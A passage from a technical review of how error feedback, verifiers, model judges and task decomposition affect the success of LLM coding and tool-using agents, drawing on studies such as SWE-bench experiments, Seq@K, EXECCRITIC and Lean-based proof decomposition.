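The choice of tasks can account for much of that difference. Verma retried every exercise that a model had failed once, and many of those needed only another attempt. İşcan removed the exercises that a few more attempts would have solved, which left more room for information to help. Both tested Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on MBPP+. Of İşcan's 47 exercises there that were still unsolved after eight attempts, the model solved 6 with the failed tests and 2 with the generic advice. Those four extra exercises amount to about 1 point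 on the whole benchmark, a difference that would have been hard to detect in Verma's comparison. İşcan also showed the models up to six failed tests at once, along with the best program so far.

The useful signal may also be weaker than the main result suggests. In a second sample of 60 pairs, the generic advice did slightly better than the failed tests, although the two conditions differed on only four pairs. İşcan also noticed that the failed program and tests beat blind resampling on pairs where an earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests. That fits the idea that anchoring does little harm when the first attempt is nearly right. But in his new experiments on such pairs, giving the model its own near-miss program and a record of its execution did no better than giving it uninformative text in the same layout.

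Another of Verma's results complicates the split into three parts. Adding failed tests raised the count when the input contained the failed program, but lowered it from 26 to 15 when the input contained only the task. Anchoring on the failed program can't explain the drop, because that program wasn't in the input. The value of an error message therefore depends on what else is in the input, and Verma's third part measures it only when the failed program is there too.

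### Agents that repeat a failed call

An agent can get stuck on a failed tool call in the same way. For example, it might try to create a calendar event with the date in the wrong format. The scaffold records the call and the error message, then prompts the model for the next action. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

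He calculated the probability that a model would write the failed call $a$ before and after the record entered its history. If $h$ is the history before the failure and $h'$ is the history with the call and its error message, the *corrective gain* is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid h) - \log \pi(a \mid h')$$

where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability of writing $a$ given $h$. A positive gain means that the record discouraged a repeat. All six models that Gumaan tested, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, had a negative average gain. In a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely. When the choice was limited to four possible calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

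Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. The probability of a repeat still rose, by 83% of the original increase. Most of the effect therefore came from the text of the call in the history, where the model could copy it. Making the error message shorter or more detailed changed little. Quoting the failed call again in the message, as many programming tools do, made a repeat more likely.

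Gumaan also let one model with 0.5 billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks. With the standard record, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures, and it solved 42% of the tasks. When the scaffold blocked the model from writing a call that had already failed, repeats fell to 8%, but it still solved 42%. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure lowered repeats to 16% but did not improve the share of tasks solved. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition, yet it solved 58% of the tasks. Gumaan does not claim to know why, and 24 tasks are too few to settle it. Copying evidently caused the loops, but removing them did not enable the model to find the right call.

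The worst option was to delete the failed call and let the model try again, which raised repeats to 80%. Blind resampling only works if the samples vary, and Gumaan's model always picked the most likely next token, so the same input produced the same call again. This explains the apparent contradiction with Verma, whose models did best when they could not see their failures. Verma's retries included some randomness, so they could produce a different program from the same input.

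### Forbidding execution for stronger models

Verma, İşcan and Gumaan all used small models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on real software repairs in *To Run or Not to Run*. They gave three agents 200 tasks from SWE-bench, half from its Lite subset and half from Verified, and repeated every task under five rules about running code, for a total of 3,000 attempts. Under the strictest rule, the agent was told not to run tests or project scripts, and the software those tests needed was missing, while the loosest rule set no limit.

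| Agent | Model | Tasks | Solved with execution forbidden | Solved with free execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

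For the two commercial agents, unrestricted code execution added 1.25 points on average, and no single difference was statistically significant. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens when it could not run code. Without execution, the agents could still open files, edit them and revise their decisions, but they could not see errors from running code or test their repairs.

Execution may still help, and the true difference could differ from 1.25 points, because a comparison with 100 tasks could easily miss an effect of several points. Lin and colleagues formally tested whether the difference was smaller than 5 points, and only one of the six comparisons passed. The ban was also incomplete, since Claude Code still obtained about 0.4 usable test results per task, compared with roughly 5 when it could run code freely. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands themselves on the Verified tasks,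 Claude Code solved 63%, which was 4 points below its result with free execution.

Error messages were also of little use on these tasks. In 62 of the 100 Verified tasks, the official repair changed a single block of code. The commercial agents finished between 54% and 66% of their tasks with one edit, and an error message cannot improve a repair that is already right. Many of the remaining failures produced no helpful error either. Claude Code failed some tasks both with and without execution, and in 81% of those where it ran its own tests, they had passed at least once. For Codex the figure was 100%. The agents' tests missed the faults that the official tests caught, which is a problem of test quality and belongs with automatic checking.

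Reading files can also replace running code. On the shop's website, an agent could have learned about `None` by opening the page file before it ran any test. Lin and colleagues let agents inspect the whole project, so their experiment measures what execution adds when an agent can also read the code. An agent working with a remote system whose code it cannot read may depend far more on error messages.

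Contamination is a further concern, because a model trained on a repair may not need feedback to produce it. Lin and colleagues compared the repairs that each agent wrote with and without execution. The two repairs were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, so the agents were not simply reproducing one memorized answer. But a model can learn a fix from its training data and still write it differently each time. Lin and colleagues also point out that the training data of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified. This offers little reassurance, because the benchmark uses bugs whose repairs were already public, and the model solved so few tasks that its results could hardly show a benefit from feedback.

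The same model did better under a rule that suggested a single test run than with no execution or free execution, solving 14% of the Lite tasks and 17% of the Verified ones. Lin and colleagues suspect that when it could run tests freely, long test printouts took up too much of its limited input, which is a problem of record-keeping over a long task. This weaker model may have benefited from a little execution feedback but been harmed by a lot of it.

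### A verdict, a critique and the grading criteria

Lin and colleagues did not compare the repair loop with blind resampling, but *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did, using several recent models. Its measure, also called Seq@K, is the share of tasks that a model solves within $K$ attempts when it sees its earlier attempts and some feedback after each failure. The paper compares this with the share solved within $K$ independent attempts, which is blind resampling.

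The simplest feedback Yen and colleagues used was binary, telling the model only that its answer had failed. This is almost the same as Verma's failure notice, but it had the opposite result for a strong model. On two sets of short programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's solve rate within five attempts was 17 to 26 points higher when it saw its failed programs and the verdict than when it started afresh each time. Yen and colleagues attribute this to its ability to work out for itself why a program failed. The solve rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash changed by at most 3.3 points with the same feedback.

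Anchoring may explain part of the contrast. Across the programming runs, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the program that had just failed, compared with 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's and none of Sonnet 4.6's. The sets contained only 45 and 40 problems, so the size of Sonnet's gain is uncertain. Still, such a gain means that seeing a failed attempt can help a capable model, even though it hurt all the small models in Verma's experiment.

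On tasks without automatic tests, the content of the feedback mattered much more. Yen and colleagues used a set of questions that require specialist knowledge. A grading model checks each answer against a hidden list of criteria. In one task, the assistant is a strength coach for women aged 18 to 70, and a 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest workout. The criteria require the assistant to refuse and give the user's gender as the reason. An answer that refuses for another reason fails, and the assistant would not learn why if it were told only that the answer failed.

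One study took the criteria that a model's first answer had failed and measured how many its best later answer satisfied. The figures combine five models with 30 tasks each. Independent retries satisfied 36.5% of these criteria, and answers after binary feedback satisfied 34.4%. With critiques from a second model that couldn't see the criteria, the figure was 36.8%, almost no better than independent retries. When the critic could see the criteria, the figure rose to 73.8%.

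Both critics wrote detailed comments, so detail alone was not enough. The critic without the criteria had the same task and answer as the model it was advising, so it could suggest improvements but had no way to identify which ones the grader would reward. The critic with the criteria had that information, which makes its result a form of oracle feedback. A real client may supply such information by explaining what is wrong with a draft, but an agent working alone would not have it, so 73.8% is a poor guide to what self-criticism could achieve.

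Even accurate feedback doesn't fix every failure. In the netball task, DeepSeek V4 Pro received a critique based on the criteria and reworded its refusal four times, but kept giving the netball team as the reason. Yen and colleagues had another model classify 842 revisions across four benchmarks, and it judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. Some revisions fixed every point raised but still failed because they broke something that had been right.

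### When an error message adds information

A failed test shows the value the program produced and the value the test expected. The first follows from the program and its input, so a sufficiently careful model could calculate it without running anything. The second comes from the person who wrote the test. If the task description determines that value, the model could work it out too. Otherwise, the error message contains a fact that the model couldn't learn by reasoning about the program. In the example of the shop's website, a model could have predicted the 0 from the code, but it couldn't have known from the bug report that the test expected `None`.

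In one comparison, Kiecker and colleagues ran the tool OpenCodeInterpreter on two versions of the same programming exercises. In the first, the initial prompt contained all the tests, and the first repair raised the completion rate by 4.6%. In the second, the model saw none of the tests until it failed them, and the first repair raised the rate by 871%. These are relative increases, so hypothetical starting rates of 75% in the first version and 8% in the second would both rise to about 78%. Both versions allowed another attempt, so the extra attempt alone is unlikely to account for such a large difference. In the second version, the first error message mostly supplied requirements that the first version had stated at the start. Later repairs added much less, although the second repair still raised the rate by 11% in the version without the tests, compared with 0.7% in the other.

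This partly explains why test output helped Verma's models so little. He notes that his exercise prompts already specified the form of the answer. A failed test in these exercises often just illustrates a stated requirement with an example. The example can still save the model some reasoning, but the small models were poor at using it, and Sonnet 4.6 could make good use of a pass-or-fail verdict alone.

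Some messages depend on information that is in neither the prompt nor the program, such as the program's running time on a particular computer, the behaviour of a library whose code the model has not read, or the reply of a remote server. Lin and colleagues expect execution to matter more for speeding up programs and for security flaws that appear only when a program runs. The research-engineering tasks in the previous section also depend on such information, because a model can guess that a change will make a program faster but has to measure it to be sure.

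The information also has to reach whatever makes the correction. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) studied agents that revise their own instructions after a failure. Feedback about the specific failure raised the repair rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by 20 points compared with feedback about another failure in the same category. For a second small model, Phi-4-mini, the increase was 7 points and could have been chance. The paper also examined records from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites a coding agent. Of 145 revisions, each prompted by a specific failed task, 12 repaired that task, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of task made no difference. In that system, one model read the failure and wrote a general proposal, and the agent that changed the code saw only the proposal.

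An error message is most likely to help when it contains a fact the model could not have inferred from its input and the model can use that fact to change its answer. Programming tasks vary widely on both counts. A failed test on a fully specified exercise may add almost nothing, while the error from a rejected request to an undocumented service may contain the only available description of the format the service accepts.

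## Automatic checking of answers

A verifier can raise a score without indicating what is wrong with an answer, as the tests did when Verma used blind resampling. It helps by showing when to stop trying. Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer, and how often they do so limits how much extra attempts can help.

### How wrong acceptances limit accuracy

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt at a task is right. If the attempts are independent, the coverage after $k$ attempts is

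$$C_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A scaffold with a perfect verifier would score exactly this.

For an imperfect verifier, let $t$ be the rate at which it accepts right answers and $f$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability $pt$, and wrong but accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.9$. If $f = 0.1$, the share is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If $f = 0.01$, it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.008), or about 96%.

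Now suppose that the scaffold submits the first answer the verifier accepts. Blind resampling carries nothing over from a rejected attempt, so whenever the verifier does accept an answer, the chance that it is right is the same 69%, whether that happens on the first attempt or the fiftieth. Extra attempts only make it less likely that the scaffold ends with nothing to submit. If $s = pt+(1-p)f$ is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, the chance of submitting a right answer within $k$ attempts is

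$$S_k = \left(1-(1-s)^k\right)\frac{pt}{s}$$

The first factor approaches 1 as $k$ grows, and the second never changes. For the example, this gives:

| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Right answer submitted, $f = 0.1$ | Right answer submitted, $f = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 84% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 94% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 96% |

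Waiting for several accepted answers and picking one at random doesn't help, because the mixture of right and wrong answers stays the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that under this rule, wrong acceptances lower accuracy by at most $k \times f$, compared with a verifier that has the same $t$ but never accepts a wrong answer. With five attempts and $f = 0.01$, that is at most 5 percentage points. Accuracy is therefore close to that of the error-free case when the budget is small, but the limit restricts it when the budget is large.

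Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If $f$ is zero, a low $t$ only means the scaffold needs more attempts. If $f$ is above zero, a low $t$ also lowers the limit, because the checker accepts fewer right answers but just as many wrong ones. Halving $t$ to 0.45 in the first example reduces the share from 69% to 53%.

The limit also depends on $p$. With the same verifier ($t = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$), a model that is right only 5% of the time has a limit of 32%. When the task is hard or the model is weak, fewer answers are right, and a larger share of the answers that pass are wrong.

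### Early experiments with repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt, rises with more independent attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

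Coverage rose much more slowly than the formula predicts for an average task. If every task had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have covered 58% of tasks, but the measured figure was 29.6%. Some tasks were easy for the model and others were nearly hopeless, and further attempts add little to either group. The formula therefore holds for a single task, and forecasting coverage for a whole benchmark requires the spread of $p$ as well as its average.

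Coverage is only useful if something can pick out the right answers. Brown and colleagues showed this with MATH, a set of maths problems whose answers a program can't check without the key. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to choose one answer per problem without the key, by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct.

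Voting stops improving because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts can't win the vote. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that coverage depends on what the model can ever produce, while voting depends on whether its most common answer is right. The reward model didn't have this limitation, since it could select a rare answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions with correct final answers from a similar set of school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, so a better judge could have used the reasoning to recognize correct solutions.

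The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is coverage, not the result a user without the official tests would get, because those tests both picked out the right repairs and scored them. The tests also gave inconsistent results in 11.3% of the tasks when run repeatedly on the same repair. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected programs that the dataset lists as correct.

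### When further attempts do harm

An experiment needs a second, stricter check to find the wrong answers that the first one accepted. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge whether programs were correct. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

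Weaker models produced more of these wrong programs that pass. For several of them, the share of passing programs that were right was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. More attempts could not raise a model's accuracy above that share, so these models could never match GPT-4o. Brown and colleagues did find that five attempts with the cheaper DeepSeek model solved more SWE-bench Lite tasks than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their experiment used the same tests to choose repairs and to score them, so a wrong repair that passed counted as a success.

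Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of submitted answers that are wrong rises with the number of attempts allowed. Although each attempt is independent of the last, the share rises because the scaffold finishes the easy tasks early and later attempts go to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more often wrong.

In an invented example, half of the tasks have $p = 0.5$ and half have $p = 0.02$, with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ throughout. On the easy tasks, 90% of accepted answers are right, but on the hard ones only 16% are. With one attempt per task, the scaffold submits right answers to 23% of all tasks and wrong answers to 7%. With no limit on attempts, it submits right answers to 53% and wrong answers to 47%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after three attempts, even if computation is free.

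The measurements on HumanEval+ showed the same pattern. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. At lower penalties, the best number varied a good deal between models, because wrong acceptances increased quickly for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models.

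Most of the wrong acceptances came from the tasks with the poorest tests, so $f$ varies across programming tasks. A program that checks mathematical proofs has an $f$ of practically zero. A login attempt is similar, because the system either grants access or doesn't. Software tests range from nearly as reliable as these to nearly useless, depending on who wrote them and what they knew.

### Tests that the agent writes itself

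In a real repair, the official tests don't exist yet, so the agent has to write its own. Suppose the shop's project had no test for customers without orders. A model that makes the function return 0 for these customers would probably also write a test that expects 0. The repair would pass that test and the agent would stop, even though the page still fails to print "No orders yet".

The agent writes both the patch and the test from one reading of the bug report, so a misreading affects both. For this mistake, $f$ is close to 1, even if the same test would catch a typing error every time. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that most of the failed repairs they examined had passed the agent's own tests. Asking the agent for more tests doesn't necessarily help, because the same misreading can affect all of them.

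The formula shows how much it helps for checks to err independently. Suppose an agent runs two checks, each with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, and submits only answers that pass both. If the checks err independently, the pair accepts 81% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, and with $p = 0.2$ about 95% of the accepted answers are right. If they always make the same mistakes, that share is 69%, the same as with one check.

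*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that separates the two roles. A test agent reads the bug report and the original code and writes a test without seeing any repair. The scaffold runs this test on the original code, where it has to fail, because a test that passes there can't have detected the bug. The scaffold then freezes the test so that the repair agent can't change it. The repair agent writes a patch, and the scaffold runs the test on the patched code. If the patch fails, the agent receives the output and may revise the patch up to five times. The scaffold submits the first patch that passes.

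One of their cases comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The code had to reject an argument of the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only when the argument was non-empty, so it accepted an empty list. This patch failed the frozen test, which supplied an empty list and required an error, so the agent extended the check to empty lists. An agent that had overlooked empty lists in its patch would probably have overlooked them in its own test too.

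#### The effect of test quality

The main experiment, on SWE-bench Verified, varied the source of the tests and kept the same repair agent, which used the open model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. Tao and colleagues counted a test as reliable if it failed on the original code and passed on the official repair.

| Source of the tests | Reliable tests | Tasks solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first patch submitted) | – | 61.2% | – |
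| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% | −3.9 |
| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | +4.1 |
| Official tests (oracle feedback) | – | 69.4% | +8.2 |

This is strong evidence that the quality of the check matters, not just its presence. Every row with tests allowed the same number of revisions, yet the results ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 8.2, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference. The comparison with the first row is less controlled, because the baseline didn't have the extra computation used to write tests and revise patches.

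Unlike the limit on resampling, the loss in the second row arises when a test rejects a correct patch and the agent then breaks the patch while trying to satisfy the test. A weak test that accepts a wrong patch can't push the score below the baseline, because the scaffold submits the patch it would have submitted anyway. A low $t$ is therefore much more dangerous under revision, which can lose a correct answer, than under blind resampling, where a wrongful rejection only leads to another attempt. The repair agent was allowed to submit a patch that failed a test it considered wrong, but evidently it didn't do so often enough.

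Even the tests from GPT-5.6 achieved only half of the gain from the official ones. A test can meet the definition of reliable and still check only part of what the bug report requires. GPT-5.6's results as the repair agent, with tests it had also generated, point the same way:

| Benchmark | No tests | Generated tests | Official tests | Share of the official tests' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% | about half |
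| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% | 6% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the official tests raised the score by 11.8 points, but the generated tests raised it by only 0.7. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test, aimed at a single behaviour, misses too much on this benchmark. A typical task on Pro has three official tests that the repair must newly pass, and the average is 14. On Verified, a typical task has one and the average is three. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks also differ in other ways. If their explanation is right, agents can gain little from automatic checks even in a domain that allows them, because a thorough check is hard to write.

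Training the repair agent as well raised its score without tests to 68.3%. The score rose to 72.6% with tests from the trained test agent and to 77.6% with the official tests.

Separate agents don't guarantee independent errors. In most of these comparisons, both agents ran on the same model or closely related versions of it and read the same bug report, so they could misread it in the same way. The oracle result isn't a strict upper limit, since a better repair agent or more revisions might achieve a better result with the same tests. The repair agent also saw the output of each failed test, so the experiment measures verification and diagnosis together. A version that returned only "pass" or "fail" would separate them, but Tao and colleagues did not run one.

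### What a perfect selector could add

A verifier can also choose among the results of different scaffolds. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic scaffold design, compared five open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 tasks, and the others solved between 102 and 119. But 184 tasks were solved by at least one scaffold, and only 52 were solved by all five.

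A selector that always recognised a correct repair would therefore have raised the score from 49% to 61% without changing the model or the scaffolds. That gain of 37 tasks is larger than most of the gains from redesigning a scaffold in the earlier comparisons, but it requires running all five scaffolds on every task.

Hao and colleagues conclude that each scaffold leads the model to a different set of solvable problems, but some of the 37 tasks probably reflect luck. Five runs of a single scaffold also solve more tasks in total than one run does. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, five runs nearly doubled the number of tasks solved, although that model started from a much lower score. Separating the two effects would require comparing the five scaffolds with five runs of the best one. A selector would capture both kinds of gain, so the distinction doesn't affect its value, but it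 does matter when deciding whether to build five scaffolds or run one five times.

### Models as judges

Tests, proof checkers and answer keys cover few of the tasks that people want done. For the rest, a scaffold has to rely on another model to judge the answers. Such judges have become much more useful since the reward models of 2024, at least in programming.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read the full record of an attempted software repair and predict whether it had worked. The model answers "yes" or "no" without running any code, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the attempt's score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

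More attempts can make a poor judge's choices worse. When the training set had fewer than about 5,000 examples, the share of correct choices sometimes fell as the number of attempts grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong repair unlike those in the training set, and the scaffold will choose that repair if the judge mistakenly scores it highest. In the limit derived above, accuracy levels off but never falls, because the formula assumes that the scaffold takes the first accepted answer. A scaffold that takes the highest-scoring answer instead favors the answers that the judge overrates most.

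Choosing the best of many attempts also demands less of a judge than deciding when to stop. Shum and colleagues compared two judges that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. One was much better overall at separating successful attempts from failed ones, and its scores were about three times closer to the true chance of success. The other often gave failed attempts high scores and successful ones low scores. This second judge could still find a good attempt among 32, but a scaffold that used it to stop at the first score above some threshold would have done badly.

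Shum and colleagues used test results to label each of the judge's training examples as a success or a failure, so these results don't show that a judge can replace a formal check. A judge of legal briefs would need thousands of briefs with known outcomes, which are much harder to obtain than test results.

#### A judge on questions without tests

Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, tested a judge on GAIA, where an agent can't run a program to confirm its answer. The judge is a second model that keeps a summary of the facts the environment has confirmed. When the agent proposes a final answer, the judge decides whether those facts support it. If they don't, the agent has to continue. The full system also includes a critic that blocks invalid commands, but Vohra and colleagues ran a version without it. The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved on one attempt, in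 percentage points.

| Agent's model | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | +4.9 | −3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

The judge helped at least as much on the questions as on the repairs, which suggests that checking can help even where no tests exist. One reason may be that the coding agents could already check their own work. The judge rejected about 55% of Opus 4.5's proposed answers on GAIA but only 21% on SWE-bench, where the agent had usually run suitable tests first. However, GAIA has only 165 questions, so differences of a few points between the columns are uncertain. The second model also replaces part of the agent's history with its summary, and the table doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of judging.

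Judging was still harder without tests. Vohra and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, read 100 records from each of several configurations with Opus 4.5 as the agent. Opus 4.7 found that the judge had accepted an answer on poor evidence in 16% to 26% of the GAIA records, compared with 0% to 8% on SWE-bench. These figures are one model's assessment of another, and Opus 4.7 may have missed some of the same errors the judge missed.

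The judge's quality mattered here as much as the tests' quality did in software repair. With Opus 4.5 as the agent on GAIA, the full system scored 3 to 5 points below the plain agent when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. When Opus 4.5 was also the judge, the full system scored 0.2 to 1 point above the plain agent, a difference within the range of chance. Haiku 4.5 was also the judge for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench, where it rejected 93% of the proposed answers and the score fell by 3.5 points. An agent that has to keep working after it finds a correct answer can spoil that answer, as the repair agent did with unreliable tests.

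## Splitting a task into subgoals

Most of the checks described so far apply to a finished answer. On a long task, a scaffold can also divide the work into subgoals and check each one before the next begins. This matters because an agent that rarely fails at any single step can still fail most tasks that need many steps.

### An example with 20 steps

Suppose the shop moves its order records to a new database. The job takes 20 steps, such as exporting the orders, converting the dates and rewriting each page that reads the orders. An agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 steps right in one pass is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

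Now suppose the scaffold allows three complete attempts, and a perfect check at the end recognises a correct result. The chance of success rises to 32%. If the scaffold instead checks every step perfectly and allows up to three attempts at each, the chance rises to 98%. With $p$ for the chance of getting one step right, $n$ for the number of steps and $k$ for the number of attempts, the three formulas are:

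$$\text{one pass} = p^n \qquad \text{whole attempts} = 1-(1-p^n)^k \qquad \text{attempts per step} = \left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^n$$

Checking each step also saves work, if the checks take little work to run. Most steps succeed the first time, so the agent carries out about 22 steps on average, compared with about 53 for the three whole attempts. When the only check comes at the end, one wrong step can waste 19 right ones. With only that final check, the scaffold would have to allow about 30 whole attempts to reach 98%.

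The advantage grows with the length of the task:

| Steps | One pass | Three whole attempts | Three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 32% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 95% |

Dividing the job into steps achieves none of this by itself. If the scaffold gives each step to a separate model call but checks nothing, the chance of success is still 12%. It is also 12% if the scaffold checks each step but never retries failed ones, although the checks then show that something went wrong.

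### When the assumptions fail

The 98% figure assumes that errors are independent, that the 20 steps together complete the whole job, and that the checks are never wrong.

Retrying helps less when a mistake comes from a misunderstanding, because the agent will probably make it again. Suppose half of the 10% failure rate comes from steps that the agent gets wrong however often it tries. With three attempts per step, the agent then completes the task only 36% of the time. A misunderstanding can also cause several steps to fail in the same run. The errors are then concentrated in fewer runs, so a single pass succeeds more than 12% of the time and splitting the task helps less.

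The split itself can be wrong. If the plan for the shop leaves out the page that shows average orders, the agent can pass all 20 checks and still break that page. If the planner finds a valid split 70% of the time, success is at most 69%, even with perfect checks on every step.

Imperfect checks let some errors through, and 20 checks give 20 chances for this to happen. If each check accepts 10% of wrong steps, success falls from 98% to 79%. If each accepts half of them, success falls to 34%. Many tasks have no good check until the end. For example, a lawyer can confirm that every case cited in a brief exists, but not that the opening argument was the right one to build on.

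### One step per model call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task into the smallest possible subtasks, so that each model call produces a single step. Although each of the million calls can fail, a single long call also becomes exponentially less likely to be right as it gets longer, according to the paper. More importantly, separate calls let the system correct an error at the step where it occurs.

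To have a 50% chance of completing a million steps without an error, a system can average only about 7 errors per 10 million steps, so it needs some form of correction at every step.

A majority vote among several answers to the same step can correct errors without a verifier. In the 20-step example, taking the majority of three independent answers raises the reliability of each step from 90% to at least 97.2%, and the chance of completing the task from 12% to at least 57%. With five answers per step, the chance of completing the task is at least 84%. Voting suits small steps better than the difficult maths problems that Brown and colleagues used, because the right answer to a small step is usually the most common one.

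Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, so MAKER discards outputs whose structure suggests a higher risk of error, especially errors that several calls would share. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* calls this "red-flagging".

MAKER's approach requires a task that people can break into tiny steps, each of which the model can complete without seeing the rest of the work. A bug report doesn't list the steps needed to fix the bug, and finding them is often most of the job. MAKER is therefore good evidence that errors need not accumulate over a long task, but weak evidence about tasks whose steps nobody knows in advance.

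### Decomposition with an exact checker

Formal proofs come closest to meeting the assumptions of the 20-step example. Lean is a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every part follows. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used Lean to compare several scaffolds for the same model, GPT-5.3 Codex. Each task required the model to write a program and prove that it met a formal specification.

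Tan orders the possible methods from simplest to most structured: one attempt, best of $n$ (blind resampling with Lean as the verifier), iterative repair using Lean's error messages, and hierarchical decomposition, which splits the proof into smaller claims.

The system first tries to prove the theorem directly. If Lean rejects the proof, a model writes a sketch that lists intermediate claims without proving them. The scaffold turns each claim into a separate task for a worker model, which tries to prove it. If the proof fails, the worker repairs it or splits the claim again, up to a fixed depth. The scaffold then inserts the finished proofs into the sketch, and Lean checks the complete proof.

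One task was to join two lists of numbers and prove that the result was right. The program was a single short expression, but direct repair failed to complete the proof. The full scaffold split the proof into three claims: the new list is as long as the two originals together, its first part matches the first list, and the rest matches the second. It proved each claim separately and combined them into the required theorem.

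Lean can also check that the claims in a sketch would be enough to establish the theorem before anyone has proved them. Few other kinds of task let a scaffold test how it has split the task before doing the work.

#### Results on the pilot tasks

The main comparison used 26 tasks left over from a larger set after a baseline run had solved the others. One attempt had already failed on all of them, so its score here is zero by construction. The other results were:

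| Method | Tasks solved, out of 26 | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt with up to five repairs | 12 | 159 |
| Shallow decomposition | 7 | 4,204 |
| Shallow decomposition with repair | 14 | 4,945 |
| Recursive decomposition | 11 | 5,962 |
| Recursive decomposition with a larger budget | 15 | 8,775 |
| Recursive decomposition with repair and progress checks | 17 | 5,104 |
| Full scaffold with a proof reviser | 18 | 3,231 |

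The proof reviser is a model that decides whether to keep repairing a proof, change the plan, split a claim further or give up on it.

Splitting a task gave worse results than direct repair unless there was a good way to repair the parts. Shallow decomposition without repair solved 7 tasks, five fewer than direct repair, although it made 26 times as many model calls. Adding repair doubled its score to 14 with only 18% more calls. Lean checked the claims in both versions, so the improvement came from acting on the result of the check. Deeper decomposition with weak repair scored 11, so the extra depth did not compensate for the weak repair.

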